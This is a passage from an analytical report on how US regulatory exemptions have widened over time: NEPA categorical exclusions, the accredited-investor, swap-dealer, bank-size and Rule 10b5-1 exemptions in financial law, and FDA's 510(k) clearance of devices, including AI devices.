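The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) published new guidance on exclusions in November 2010, seven months after the blowout. CEQ had already recommended better documentation and periodic review in a 2006 draft, *Establishing, Revising, and Using Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act*.

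Under the final version, an agency that wanted a new exclusion had to support it with evidence. It could use its records of similar projects, measure the effects of small demonstration projects, or cite expert opinion and published research. It also had to explain its reasoning to the public and take comments, according to Legal Planet's *CEQ finalizes guidance for categorical exclusions* (2010), a post on an environmental law blog. CEQ rejected calls to grandfather existing exclusions and encouraged agencies to review all of them at least every seven years. On that schedule, the Gulf exclusion would have come up for review several times before 2009.

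But this was advice, and an agency that ignored the seven-year interval faced no penalty. The Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned Quarterly Report* (2010) told the department's staff that the guidance imposed no new requirements.

### The law of 2023 and the repeal of 2025

Congress added exclusions to the text of the National Environmental Policy Act through the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. It defined them as classes of action that an agency has found "normally" do not significantly affect the environment. The new definition omits the phrase "individually or cumulatively."

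Congress also let agencies adopt each other's exclusions. The adopting agency has to identify the exclusion, consult the agency that wrote it, tell the public which one it plans to use, and document the adoption. Before 2023 an agency could cite another's experience as evidence, but it had to establish its own exclusion.

CEQ repealed its central rules effective April 11, 2025, after an appeals court concluded that CEQ had never had the power to issue binding ones. It confirmed the repeal in January 2026. Each agency now follows the statute and its own procedures. In February, the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it had moved most of its procedures from its regulations to a handbook. A handbook is easier to change than a regulation, whether to correct the procedures or to loosen them.

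### The 2010 and 2026 guidance compared

On April 9, 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) replaced its 2010 guidance with *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026). Like the 2010 guidance, the new document is only advice, but agencies have started to cite it. The table compares their main points.

| | 2010 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
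| Meaning of "normally" | No significant effects, whether individual or cumulative, in the normal case | "Considerably more often than not" |
| Public comment on a new exclusion | Required | Optional, unless another law requires it |
| Numerical limits | Agencies should state the limits on an exclusion's use | Agencies should state the limits, and experience may justify loosening or removing them |
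| Extraordinary circumstances | Further review if a project *may* have a significant effect | Further review if a significant adverse effect is *likely* |
| Exclusion that its originator has dropped | Did not arise, since each agency had to establish its own | An adopter may keep using it while the reasons for it remain valid |
| Periodic review | At least every seven years | No set interval |

The new meaning of "normally" could matter most. CEQ did not give a percentage for "considerably more often than not." If it meant 75%, an agency could exempt a class in which one project in four would do significant damage, and rely on its staff to catch those projects one by one. The test is also based on how many projects do significant damage, regardless of how severe the damage is. Offshore wells would pass easily, because more than 99% of them do not spill. Agencies can still apply a stricter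 standard, and a judge might reject CEQ's reading.

CEQ has a reasonable argument for relying on experience to loosen numerical limits. If an agency exempts trails up to 20 miles long, later assesses forty longer trails, and finds no significant effects from any of them, keeping the limit would only produce a forty-first assessment with the same result. But an agency learns mainly from the projects it reviews. Once it removes the limit, it will assess few long trails, so it may not notice if they start to cause damage.

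The change to extraordinary circumstances follows a similar logic. In 2009 a single listed circumstance was enough to stop BLM from using one of its ordinary exclusions. Under the 2026 guidance an agency may still use the exclusion if it decides that significant harm is unlikely, or if it changes the project to avoid the harm, and it should briefly record why. An agency should not have to write an assessment of a roof repair because an endangered bird is nesting a mile away, but officials now decide that harm is unlikely without the study that would show whether it is.

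Agencies can now adopt another agency's exclusion more easily than they can write a new one. CEQ also cautioned them against requiring public comment before an adoption, because it thought this would frustrate the purpose of the 2023 law. It told them that they should consult CEQ about new exclusions but need not do so about adoptions.

An agency that has adopted another agency's exclusion may keep using it after the first agency drops it. That is fair if the first agency dropped it because it no longer does that kind of work. If the first agency dropped it because projects had caused unexpected damage, the reasons for adopting it would no longer be valid, and the adopting agency should stop using it. But someone there would have to find out and act.

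Agencies do not always use their new freedom to skip comments. Interior still asked for them when it proposed an exclusion for thinning forests in April 2026 (Department of the Interior, *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures for the Bureau of Land Management*, 2026). It made the exclusion final in August.

### Borrowed exclusions

CEQ now keeps a searchable database of more than 2,000 exclusions from over 80 agencies, partly to help agencies find ones to adopt. In the largest of the recent adoptions, BLM adopted 65 exclusions from 15 agencies (Department of the Interior, *Notice of Adoption of Categorical Exclusions Under Section 109*, 2025). They cover work such as removing asbestos, darting wild horses with birth-control vaccines, and cutting timber on up to 2,800 acres to make forests more resilient.

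Two of the 65 show how adoption can widen an exemption in steps. One, from the Navy, covers exploration for oil, gas and geothermal energy before the government leases the land. The other, from the Forest Service, covers mineral and energy investigations that last a year or less and need no more than a mile of temporary road. BLM adopted both in April 2024, but only for geothermal exploration. In 2025 it adopted them in full, so they now cover oil and gas exploration as well.

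BLM reasoned that its projects resemble those of the agencies that wrote the exclusions, so the effects should be similar. That is probably true for road repairs but less obvious for energy exploration, because the Navy and BLM manage very different land. The notice records that BLM consulted the other agencies about their experience, but it gives no evidence on individual exclusions.

The Department of Homeland Security, whose emergency agency pays for rebuilding after disasters, adopted 35 exclusions from other agencies in August 2026. For several of them, it said its own exclusions were too narrow. Its exclusion for new pipelines was limited to one acre, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Categorical Exclusions under Section 109* (2026). The Energy Department exclusion it adopted covers segments generally less than 20 miles long on previously disturbed strips of land. If the strip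 is 50 feet wide, 20 miles of it covers about 121 acres. The department also used adoption to get past its 200- and 400-foot height limits for radio towers.

The old limits may well have been too strict, since a town that has lost its water pipe in a flood should not have to wait months for a study of a replacement in the same trench. The department also adopted the Energy Department's conditions along with its text, and said it would document every use. But if it had raised its own limit from one acre to 121, CEQ's guidance would have called for a written record showing that the larger projects are normally harmless. By adopting another agency's exclusion, it could rely on that agency's record.

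### A longer list and unreviewed harm

The number of exclusions is a poor guide to how much harm escapes review. Some adopted exclusions exempt almost nothing new. Homeland Security could already spray pesticides under its own exclusions and adopted another only because its wording was more specific. When BLM copies an exclusion for repairing trails, the national total may rise by one even though the trails are the same. Risk can also grow without a new exclusion, as it did through drift in the Gulf.

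Exclusions made up 96% of energy reviews at the Energy Department and 87% at BLM. The best evidence that agencies still look harder at larger projects is Zapatka and Landau's finding about solar capacity. Some exclusions in the data mention solar plants of more than 500 megawatts, but they covered transmission lines, small changes or paperwork rather than the plants themselves. The Arrow Canyon project in Nevada, a 200-megawatt plant, got closer scrutiny.

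That is good evidence against the idea that agencies routinely use exclusions to approve huge solar farms. It is weaker evidence on whether unreviewed harm is growing. The data run roughly from 2000 to 2025, so they mostly predate the recent adoptions and the new guidance, and they are substantially complete only for the Energy Department and BLM. Capacity is also an imperfect measure of harm. It doesn't apply to exploratory oil wells, and a small solar farm in tortoise habitat could do more damage than a large one on an old parking lot.

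Zapatka and Landau also criticize recent policy, warning that when an agency uses an exclusion mainly for speed, it risks lawsuits and larger environmental effects than it expected. They recommend that all agencies publish their decisions to use exclusions.

Publication would let outside auditors visit a random sample of excluded projects a few years later and compare the damage with what officials had presumed. But the 2026 guidance doesn't require agencies to notify the public each time they use an adopted exclusion. If agencies also keep poor records, auditors could not even repeat GAO's simple 2009 count, which found that BLM had missed one section 390 approval in six.

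## How did exemptions in financial regulation widen?

Many exemptions in US financial law depend on a number, such as a household's wealth or a bank's assets, so their growth is easier to measure than that of environmental exclusions. Four of them each widened in a different way.

| Exemption | Original terms | Later terms | How it widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited investors may buy unregistered securities | Income above $200,000 or net worth above $1 million (1982) | Same sums, plus a joint-income test for couples and some professional licenses | Inflation eroded the sums |
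| Small swap dealers need not register | Up to $3 billion of dealing a year, after a temporary $8 billion line (2012) | Up to $8 billion (2018) | Regulators made the temporary line permanent |
| Smaller banks avoid the strictest federal standards | Under $50 billion in assets (2010) | Under $250 billion (2018) | Congress raised the line |
| Executives with a trading plan have a defense against insider-trading charges | A plan written without inside information (2000) | The same, plus a waiting period and other limits (2022) | Executives exploited the terms until regulators tightened them |

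### Accredited investors

A company that sells securities, such as stocks and bonds, to the public must normally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information about its business. Under Regulation D, which the SEC adopted in 1982, a company or investment fund can skip registration if it sells only or almost only to accredited investors. The SEC presumes that these investors can look after themselves because they understand what they are buying or can afford to lose the money.

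A person can qualify as an accredited investor with a net worth above $1 million or a steady income above $200,000. The SEC has never adjusted either threshold for inflation. Prices roughly tripled between 1982 and 2022, so an indexed wealth test would have reached about $3 million.

The SEC's staff measured the effect in a December 2023 report, summarized by the securities-law blog Cooley PubCo (2023). The number of US households that qualified rose from 1.51 million (1.8%) in 1983 to 24.3 million (18.5%) in 2022. If the SEC had indexed the sums, 8.5 million households (6.5%) would have qualified in 2022. So about 16 million households, nearly two-thirds of the 2022 total, qualified only because the sums stayed fixed. Inflation multiplied the share by about 2.8, less than the almost sixfold rise in the hypothetical wealth line described earlier. But the staff expect about 30% of households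 to qualify by 2032 if nothing changes.

A change in how Americans save for retirement has also widened the exemption. In 1982 many workers expected a professionally managed pension. Now more workers hold their own retirement accounts, which count toward net worth. An engineer who retires with $1.1 million in such an account and no other savings is an accredited investor, although losing that money would leave them without most of their retirement income. The staff noted that people in this position may have little investing experience and no adviser.

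The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires the SEC to review the definition of an accredited investor every four years but does not require the agency to change it. SEC staff reviewed the definition in 2015, 2019 and 2023 (SEC, 2023). In the first two reviews, the staff raised the idea of indexing the dollar thresholds every four years, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's summary, *Recent SEC Review of Accredited Investor Definition* (2024). In 2020 the SEC asked the public about a one-time adjustment, received mixed comments and made no adjustment, but it did allow people to qualify by holding certain professional licenses. In 2023 the staff made no recommendation.

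In 2011 the SEC made the wealth test stricter by no longer counting the value of a person's home toward the $1 million, as the Dodd-Frank Act had directed. But inflation kept loosening the test.

Supporters of the wide definition say that it helps young companies raise money. Companies and funds raised $19.8 trillion under Regulation D from 2009 through 2022, and about 99.7% of the investors were accredited. Operating companies, many of them small start-ups, made 66% of the offerings but raised 14% of the money. Private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, raised the rest. A smaller pool of investors could still hurt a start-up that depends on a dozen local backers. The totals also do not show how much start-ups raise from households above the current wealth threshold but below the indexed one.

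Another defense is that raising the thresholds would shut out people in poorer regions and minority groups, fewer of whom would meet the higher tests. Some commenters in 2020 also pointed out that wealth is a poor measure of financial skill, so the tests exclude knowledgeable people who are not rich. In 2022, a small-business committee that advises the SEC took a middle position, recommending that the thresholds stay the same but that the SEC consider indexing them to inflation from then on. Indexing would have kept the exemption from widening further without reversing the widening that had already occurred.

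Some evidence suggests that accredited investors know more than other people. Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership*, analyzed a survey of 6,392 people for the SEC. They estimated that 12.6% of individuals qualify, fewer than the household figure suggests, partly because one person in a household may qualify when the others do not. Those who qualified scored higher on financial literacy, knowledge of mutual funds and basic arithmetic. But this compares all accredited investors with everyone else, while the argument about indexing concerns only those who qualify now but would not if the thresholds had kept pace with inflation. This group's scores may be closer to those of other Americans.

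Few accredited investors use the exemption. In the survey, 4.3% of them reported owning private securities, as did 1.1% of people who did not qualify. The accredited owners make up roughly 0.5% of all the people the survey represents. The share of households the exemption covers has grown about tenfold since 1983, but the harm has probably grown much less. Nobody can say how much the harm has grown, because the SEC's staff lack good data on how sophisticated these investors are or what information sellers give them.

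On September 30, 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for comments on letting certified public accountants, chartered financial analysts and holders of several other credentials qualify as accredited investors. It also asked about an exam that would be written by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. Anyone 18 or older could take the exam, which would have roughly 75 questions and cost about $100 (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*). A House bill would let people qualify by getting professional advice (Almazora, 2026, *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients*). The SEC's announcement does not mention indexing.

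An exam would answer the complaint that the wealth test excludes knowledgeable people who are not rich, and it would measure knowledge more directly than wealth does. But a 22-year-old could pass it and then lose all their savings. The exam would also be an alternative to the wealth test, so a rich person who could not pass would still qualify. If the SEC used the exam to replace the wealth test for people with between $1 million and $3 million, it could both correct the drift and admit knowledgeable people.

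### Swap dealers

A swap is a contract in which two parties agree to exchange payments. In a simple interest-rate swap on $100 million, one party might pay a fixed 4%, or $4 million a year, while the other pays a rate that moves with the market. The $100 million, called the notional amount, never changes hands.

After swaps spread losses among financial firms in the 2008 crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required swap dealers to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and follow its rules. Congress also told the agency to exempt firms that do only a de minimis amount of dealing. In 2012 the CFTC set the threshold at $3 billion of notional amount over 12 months, equal to thirty swaps of $100 million each. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, explains that a firm must count the dealing of its unregistered affiliates, so it cannot avoid registration by splitting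 its business among subsidiaries.

To give firms time to adjust, the CFTC began with a temporary threshold of $8 billion, due to fall to $3 billion at the end of 2017. It postponed the drop twice, the second time to the end of 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2018), a legal blog. In November 2018, the commissioners voted unanimously to make the $8 billion threshold permanent. In Giancarlo (2018), *Statement of Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding the Final Rule*, the agency's chairman praised the decision for assuring the market that the threshold would not fall.

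This resembles the governor's suspension of dam reviews, since firms had six years to arrange their business around relief that the agency had called temporary. The exemption did not widen relative to the limit firms actually faced, which never changed. But a dealer can now be about 2.7 times as large and remain exempt as it could have been under the rule the CFTC had promised.

Inflation narrows this exemption, as it did the one for small workshops. Prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2012, so $8 billion now represents about as much dealing as $5.7 billion did then. If the CFTC leaves the threshold unchanged for a few more decades, the exemption could shrink to the size the agency originally planned.

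The CFTC had a good argument for keeping the $8 billion threshold. A few large banks do most swap dealing and have to register under either threshold, so a lower one would probably require many small firms to register but cover little more of the market. Berkovitz (2018), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception*, supported the change and wrote that it relied on extensive data analysis. Market share is a better basis for a threshold than the number of firms because it is closer to risk-weighted coverage.

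Market share is less useful for measuring harm to customers. A small dealer could sell a town a swap that the town does not understand, and the town could lose millions on a contract that is tiny relative to the whole market. The CFTC kept a separate $25 million threshold for dealing with public bodies and certain employee benefit plans, according to Mayer Brown's *CFTC Permanently Sets the Swap Dealer De Minimis Threshold at $8 Billion* (2018). This is 1/320 of the general $8 billion threshold, and it gives the customers who may most need protection a limit based on their own situation.

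Defenders of the $8 billion threshold also worried that smaller firms would stop dealing if they had to register, leaving some customers with fewer choices. That is plausible, but the threshold never fell, so nobody knows how many firms would have registered and how many would have stopped dealing.

The CFTC did not adopt the other proposals to loosen its rules that it was considering in 2018, but it returned to one within months. Its *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2019) let insured banks exclude certain swaps connected with customers' loans from the total that counts toward the $8 billion registration threshold. A bank that lends a farmer money at a floating rate and sells the farmer a swap that fixes the rate is mostly helping the farmer avoid risk. But the rule also lets a bank do more than $8 billion of swap business without registering, even though the threshold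 has not changed.

### The bank-size line and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act also required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to apply stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and more cash or easily sold assets to pay depositors in a panic. They also had to take stress tests, in which officials estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession.

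In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. Adjusting for inflation since 2010 would have brought it only to about $58 billion. Supporters mainly argued that the old threshold had been too low from the start, because a $60 billion regional lender does not threaten the economy in the way a $2 trillion bank does. Much of the cost of compliance is also about the same for any bank, so it is a heavier burden for smaller ones.

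Congress let the Federal Reserve keep applying stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In 2019 it chose to relax many of those standards through changes it called tailoring.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, well above the old threshold and below the new one. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 deposit insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They rushed to do so in March 2023, and regulators closed the bank.

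The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own role and published the results that April. Vice Chair Michael Barr, who led the review, blamed the bank's managers and directors first, for failing to manage its risks. Supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and when they found problems, they did not make the bank fix them fast enough. The review also concluded that tailoring had lowered standards, made the rules more complex and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive.

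The review concluded that the old, stricter standards might not have prevented the bank's failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient, as quoted in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The wider exemption therefore probably contributed to the failure, but this has not been proven.

The American Action Forum, a policy institute that generally favors lighter regulation, disagreed about the 2018 law and blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. Higher rates did cause the bank's losses, but they hurt every bank that held long-term bonds, and most of those banks survived. A better argument for its side is that the old standards might have missed the problem. The Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession, so a bank vulnerable to rising rates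 could have passed.

bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, also found the review's conclusions about weaker supervision its most interesting but its most nebulous. It is difficult to prove that officials became less assertive, because much of the evidence is what they did not do. Barr had also taken office in 2022, so the criticism of tailoring fell mainly on Congress and on earlier officials. The finding about slow supervisors is more persuasive because it counted against the agency's own staff.

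The 2023 bank failures are good evidence against the idea that banks with less than $250 billion in assets are too small to threaten others. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the government guaranteed even its uninsured deposits because officials feared that withdrawals would spread to other banks. Signature Bank and First Republic, which failed within two months, also had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. These failures don't show that a $60 billion bank needs the same standards as banks of that size. A $100 billion threshold would have exempted most of the banks Congress was trying to help and still covered all three that failed.

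The law firm DLA Piper (2023) read the review as a sign that regulators would reverse more of the tailoring. In July 2023, the regulators proposed applying stricter capital rules to all banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Banks campaigned against the proposal, and the regulators had not adopted it by the end of 2024.

### Trading plans for executives

Executives often receive much of their pay in company stock, and they may want to sell some of it for ordinary reasons, such as buying a house. But they often have important nonpublic information about their company, and the law forbids them to trade on it. The SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 in 2000 to let them sell with less risk of a lawsuit. An executive who has no inside information can write a plan for future sales, then use the plan as a defense against insider trading claims even if they learn something important before the sales take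 place.

The safe harbor originally had few conditions. An executive could sell on the day they adopted a plan, hold several plans at once, and cancel any of them. Because insider-trading law applies only to trades, an executive who had scheduled a sale for June could learn in May that good news was coming, legally cancel the sale, and sell later at a higher price.

The text of the safe harbor did not change until 2022, but researchers noticed early that executives seemed to be using it to trade on inside information. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported on a study of 191 companies by Alan Jagolinzer, a business professor at Stanford. Only 5.2% of plan sales started before good earnings news, and more started before bad news. Jagolinzer found no conclusive proof of abuse but urged regulators to look more closely. In 2012 an association of large investors asked the SEC to require a waiting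 period, known as a cooling-off period, between adopting a plan and selling.

In *Gaming the System* (2021), Larcker, Quinn, Tayan and two colleagues presented much stronger evidence. They examined 20,595 plans that executives used to sell $105 billion of stock from 2016 to 2020. When executives first sold within 30 days of adopting a plan, the stock did 2.5% worse than its industry on average over the six months after that sale. When they waited 30 to 60 days, it did 1.5% worse, and after longer waits there was no gap. Plans with only one sale looked suspicious even after longer waits. These made up about half of all plans, although the SEC had expected executives to spread their sales out.

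The sums were modest for a typical sale, since 2.5% of the median first sale within 30 days ($573,000) is about $14,000. But there were many such sales. Executives who sold within 60 days together made $500 million more than they would have by waiting three months, according to a 2022 *Wall Street Journal* analysis.

Poor records probably delayed the response. The SEC did not require executives to disclose their plans publicly. Executives had to report a plan's adoption date only for certain restricted stock, and they mailed in 99% of those reports on paper. The SEC destroyed the reports after 90 days, so Larcker and colleagues needed a commercial data company's records for their study.

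Fich, Parrino and Tran found in 2023 that executives' sales under trading plans were generally less opportunistic than their sales outside them. This is a serious argument for the safe harbor, since executives who could not use a plan would still sell. But even if the safe harbor is better than having no plans, it could still protect a minority of sales that it should not.

In December 2022 the SEC tightened the rule. Officers and directors now can't trade under a new plan until at least 90 days after adopting it and until their company has reported that quarter's results. The SEC had first proposed a 120-day wait. It also restricted overlapping plans, limited single-sale plans to one a year and required executives to certify that they had no inside information. Companies must now disclose when their executives adopt or cancel plans. Executives with existing plans could keep selling under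 the old terms.

Critics predicted that the longer wait would drive executives away from plans. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, tested this on 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 through 2024. The share of plan sales made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. The share of all sales that used a plan fell only from 52.5% to 50.3%, although incomplete reporting before the change probably hides part of the decline. Executives who had previously sold soon after adopting a plan reduced their use of plans the most, but they did not sell more outside plans to compensate. Most legitimate users evidently found the new terms tolerable.

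Kim and colleagues also found that plan sales stopped predicting bad news. Before the change, a stock typically fell relative to the market after an executive sold under a plan, and afterward it rose slightly. Executives also became less likely to sell before disappointing earnings. One problem is that the market fell during much of the earlier period and rose during the later one. But returns after plan sales still improved more than returns after other executive sales, which faced the same market.

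Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, studied 158,000 sales by executives and reached a different conclusion. They agreed that the reform had stopped the suspicious kinds of sale, but found that executives' abnormal returns had not declined. They suggest that some executives had already cleaned up their behavior before the reform, and that others moved their opportunistic sales to just inside the new limits. Kim and colleagues also saw sales cluster 90 to 120 days after adoption and read this as compliance, but the clustering fits both explanations. A 90-day wait works best against inside information that becomes public within a few months, and does less to stop an executive who knows in January that a product will fail in the autumn.

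Even if trading did improve, the new rule may not be the only cause. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, call the evidence from Kim and colleagues compelling but point out that many companies were tightening their trading policies at the same time. Law firms had been urging them to do so since 2020, and one advised clients to adopt waiting periods before the SEC required them. The improvement was largest at companies with weak controls, which had both the most room to tighten their policies and the most trades for the SEC to stop, so either cause could explain this pattern. If company policies caused much of the improvement, a similar rule might achieve less in an industry with weaker compliance departments.

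Other investors learn something about a company from its executives' sales, so the tighter rule may also have made stock prices less efficient, though any such effect seems small. Kim and colleagues found that prices became somewhat less efficient at the companies that the reform affected most. Other research, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (2025), found that outside investors looked up those companies' filings more often after the reform and that market efficiency did not necessarily suffer.

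Executives can still cancel a trading plan at any time, and companies need not disclose the cancellation until their next quarterly or annual report. Kim and colleagues found that stocks tended to rise after the cancellations that companies disclosed, which suggests that some executives still cancel when they expect good news. Nobody can tell whether they do this less often than before, because companies did not have to report cancellations until 2023.

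## How did exemptions in medical and food law widen?

US law generally requires companies to show that a new drug, a high-risk medical device or a new food additive is safe before they sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces all three requirements, and each has exemptions for products that seem familiar, such as a device that resembles an older one or an ingredient that experts already trust. The SEC's staff used a price index to calculate how far the exemption for accredited investors had widened, but nobody can do the same here because no index measures familiarity. Researchers have, however, traced some of the products that used these exemptions.

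### Devices cleared by comparison

Congress first required FDA review of most medical devices in 1976. It sorted devices into three classes by risk and required full approval, based on evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, only for the riskiest, Class III. Thousands of devices were already in use, and Congress let them stay on the market while FDA classified them. This was unfair to companies with nearly identical new products, which would have faced a review that their established rivals had avoided. So Congress let a company sell a new device if it showed FDA that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The company files this comparison under section 510(k) of the federal drug law, and regulators call the older device the predicate.

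Congress meant the 510(k) route as a stopgap, according to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review FDA requested from the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the government on health. In 1990 Congress instead widened it by letting companies use devices cleared after 1976 as predicates, so each newly cleared device could serve as the comparison for the next. A new device now needs the same intended use as its predicate, but its technology can differ if the device is as safe and effective and raises no different safety questions. In 1997 Congress dropped the comparison for most low-risk devices and some moderate-risk ones. By 2011 about two-thirds of devices entering the market had no FDA review beforehand, about a third went through 510(k), and 1% had full approval.

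The comparisons form long chains. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes, nets that surgeons implant to support weak tissue, which FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited only one predicate, but that predicate had its own, and so on. The median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165.

Suppose each new model in such a chain fails 5% more often than its predicate, a difference too small for laboratory tests to reveal. After seven generations the newest model fails about 41% more often than the first (1.05^7 ≈ 1.41), even if every comparison was honest. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term "predicate creep" for this kind of gradual change in technology. Devices in a chain can also improve when engineers fix their predecessors' faults, and many probably have, but a series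 of comparisons does not show whether the devices have become better or worse.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The best-known chain leads to the DePuy ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves inside a metal socket. FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed a repeat operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip implants. DePuy, which had already withdrawn the implant in Australia, citing "declining demand", recalled it worldwide that year.

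*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA records to trace the implant back more than five decades through 95 devices. FDA had found its surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size equivalent to those of earlier devices, although its ball was larger. Each feature resembled something FDA had already cleared, but no earlier device had combined all three, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), published by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

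The chain ended with three metal hips sold before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat operations much more often than patients with other hips. So the ASR XL, which also failed, may have been about as safe as those three hips.

Congress meant metal-on-metal hip implants to use the 510(k) route only temporarily. They were Class III devices, which could use the route only until FDA either moved them to a lower class or began requiring full approval. In 1990 Congress told FDA to set a schedule for making those decisions. In December 2012, 19 types of Class III device were still using the 510(k) route.

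FDA proposed to end the exemption for metal-on-metal hips in January 2013 and did so in 2016, forty years after the original law. Manufacturers had to stop selling the implants until they won full approval. According to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, no FDA-approved metal-on-metal total hip replacement is now on the US market. Manufacturers gave the agency analyses of more than 2,000 failed implants, which had worn faster than the laboratory tests in the original submissions predicted.

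Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since it was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. That is plausible, but the trial would have had to be fairly large. If 1% of ordinary hips and 3% of ASR hips needed replacing in the first year, researchers would need roughly 750 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The case also cannot show how often chains end badly, because Ardaugh and colleagues traced an implant that was already notorious.

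### Verdicts on the 510(k) route

The Institute of Medicine's committee looked at the whole system and concluded that the 510(k) process could not become a real evaluation of safety while companies only had to show equivalence to an earlier device, because FDA had never individually reviewed many of those devices. It advised FDA to stop investing in the process and gather the information needed to design a replacement.

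The committee also said it did not believe there was a public-health crisis. Decades of use by doctors gave some confidence in many of the older devices, and the injury records were too poor to show much either way. *Stifling Medical Device Innovation* (Pilot 2011), written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, defended the 510(k) process and argued that growing burdens were already driving research to Europe. The committee found no data that could show whether the process helped or hurt innovation. Congress has not replaced the 510(k) process.

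*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (*JAMA*, 2023) provided better evidence on harm. It identified 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had undergone FDA's most serious kind of recall, for a high probability of grave injury or death, between 2017 and 2021. It found predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with a recall that serious.

Companies had used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer devices. Devices cleared through a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall later as devices with matched predicates that had not been recalled (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

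That ratio is large enough that faults inherited from older devices probably explain some of it, but it does not prove that they do. A fault in a ventilator is more likely to kill than a fault in a thermometer, and matching may not remove all such differences. A company can also recall a device because of one bad batch, even when the design that its successor copied has no fault.

FDA's device chief told reporters in 2012 that the agency was legally required to accept a recalled predicate unless FDA or a court had ordered it off the market, and most recalls are voluntary. In 2018 FDA talked about retiring old predicates but dropped the idea after reading the comments, MedTech Dive reported. In 2023 it drafted guidance advising companies to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

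Two years later the device maker Abbott and the industry group AdvaMed asked FDA to withdraw even that advice (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances*). They argued that it had no basis in the statute and made reviews unpredictable. The first point has some merit, since an agency that wants to change who qualifies for clearance should probably change the rule. FDA has listed the advice as "under construction."

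### AI devices

By the end of 2025, FDA had authorized 1,430 AI devices, 1,376 of them (96%) through 510(k), according to *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Most of the devices help doctors read medical images.

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 machine learning-enabled devices that FDA authorized in 2024. Companies had relied on 141 different main predicates, 50 of which (35%) did not use AI. A company with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, which requires showing that a new type of device is safe and effective. The De Novo route took a median of 372 days, compared with 151 for a 510(k) clearance, so companies have good reason to find a predicate.

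Some of the comparisons are weak. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found that three of the AI devices for intensive care it examined had predicates meant for different medical conditions, body parts and types of image. In September 2026 FDA also used 510(k) to clear a chest X-ray reader built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

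A dissimilar predicate device may matter less for software than for hip implants. FDA can test whether a program finds tumors in a set of X-rays regardless of how the program works, and it often asks for more evidence than companies first submit. In one category of image-reading software, FDA put every submission over several years on hold, each time partly because of how the company had tested the product or how well the product performed.

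Evidence from recalls is mixed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical testing. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

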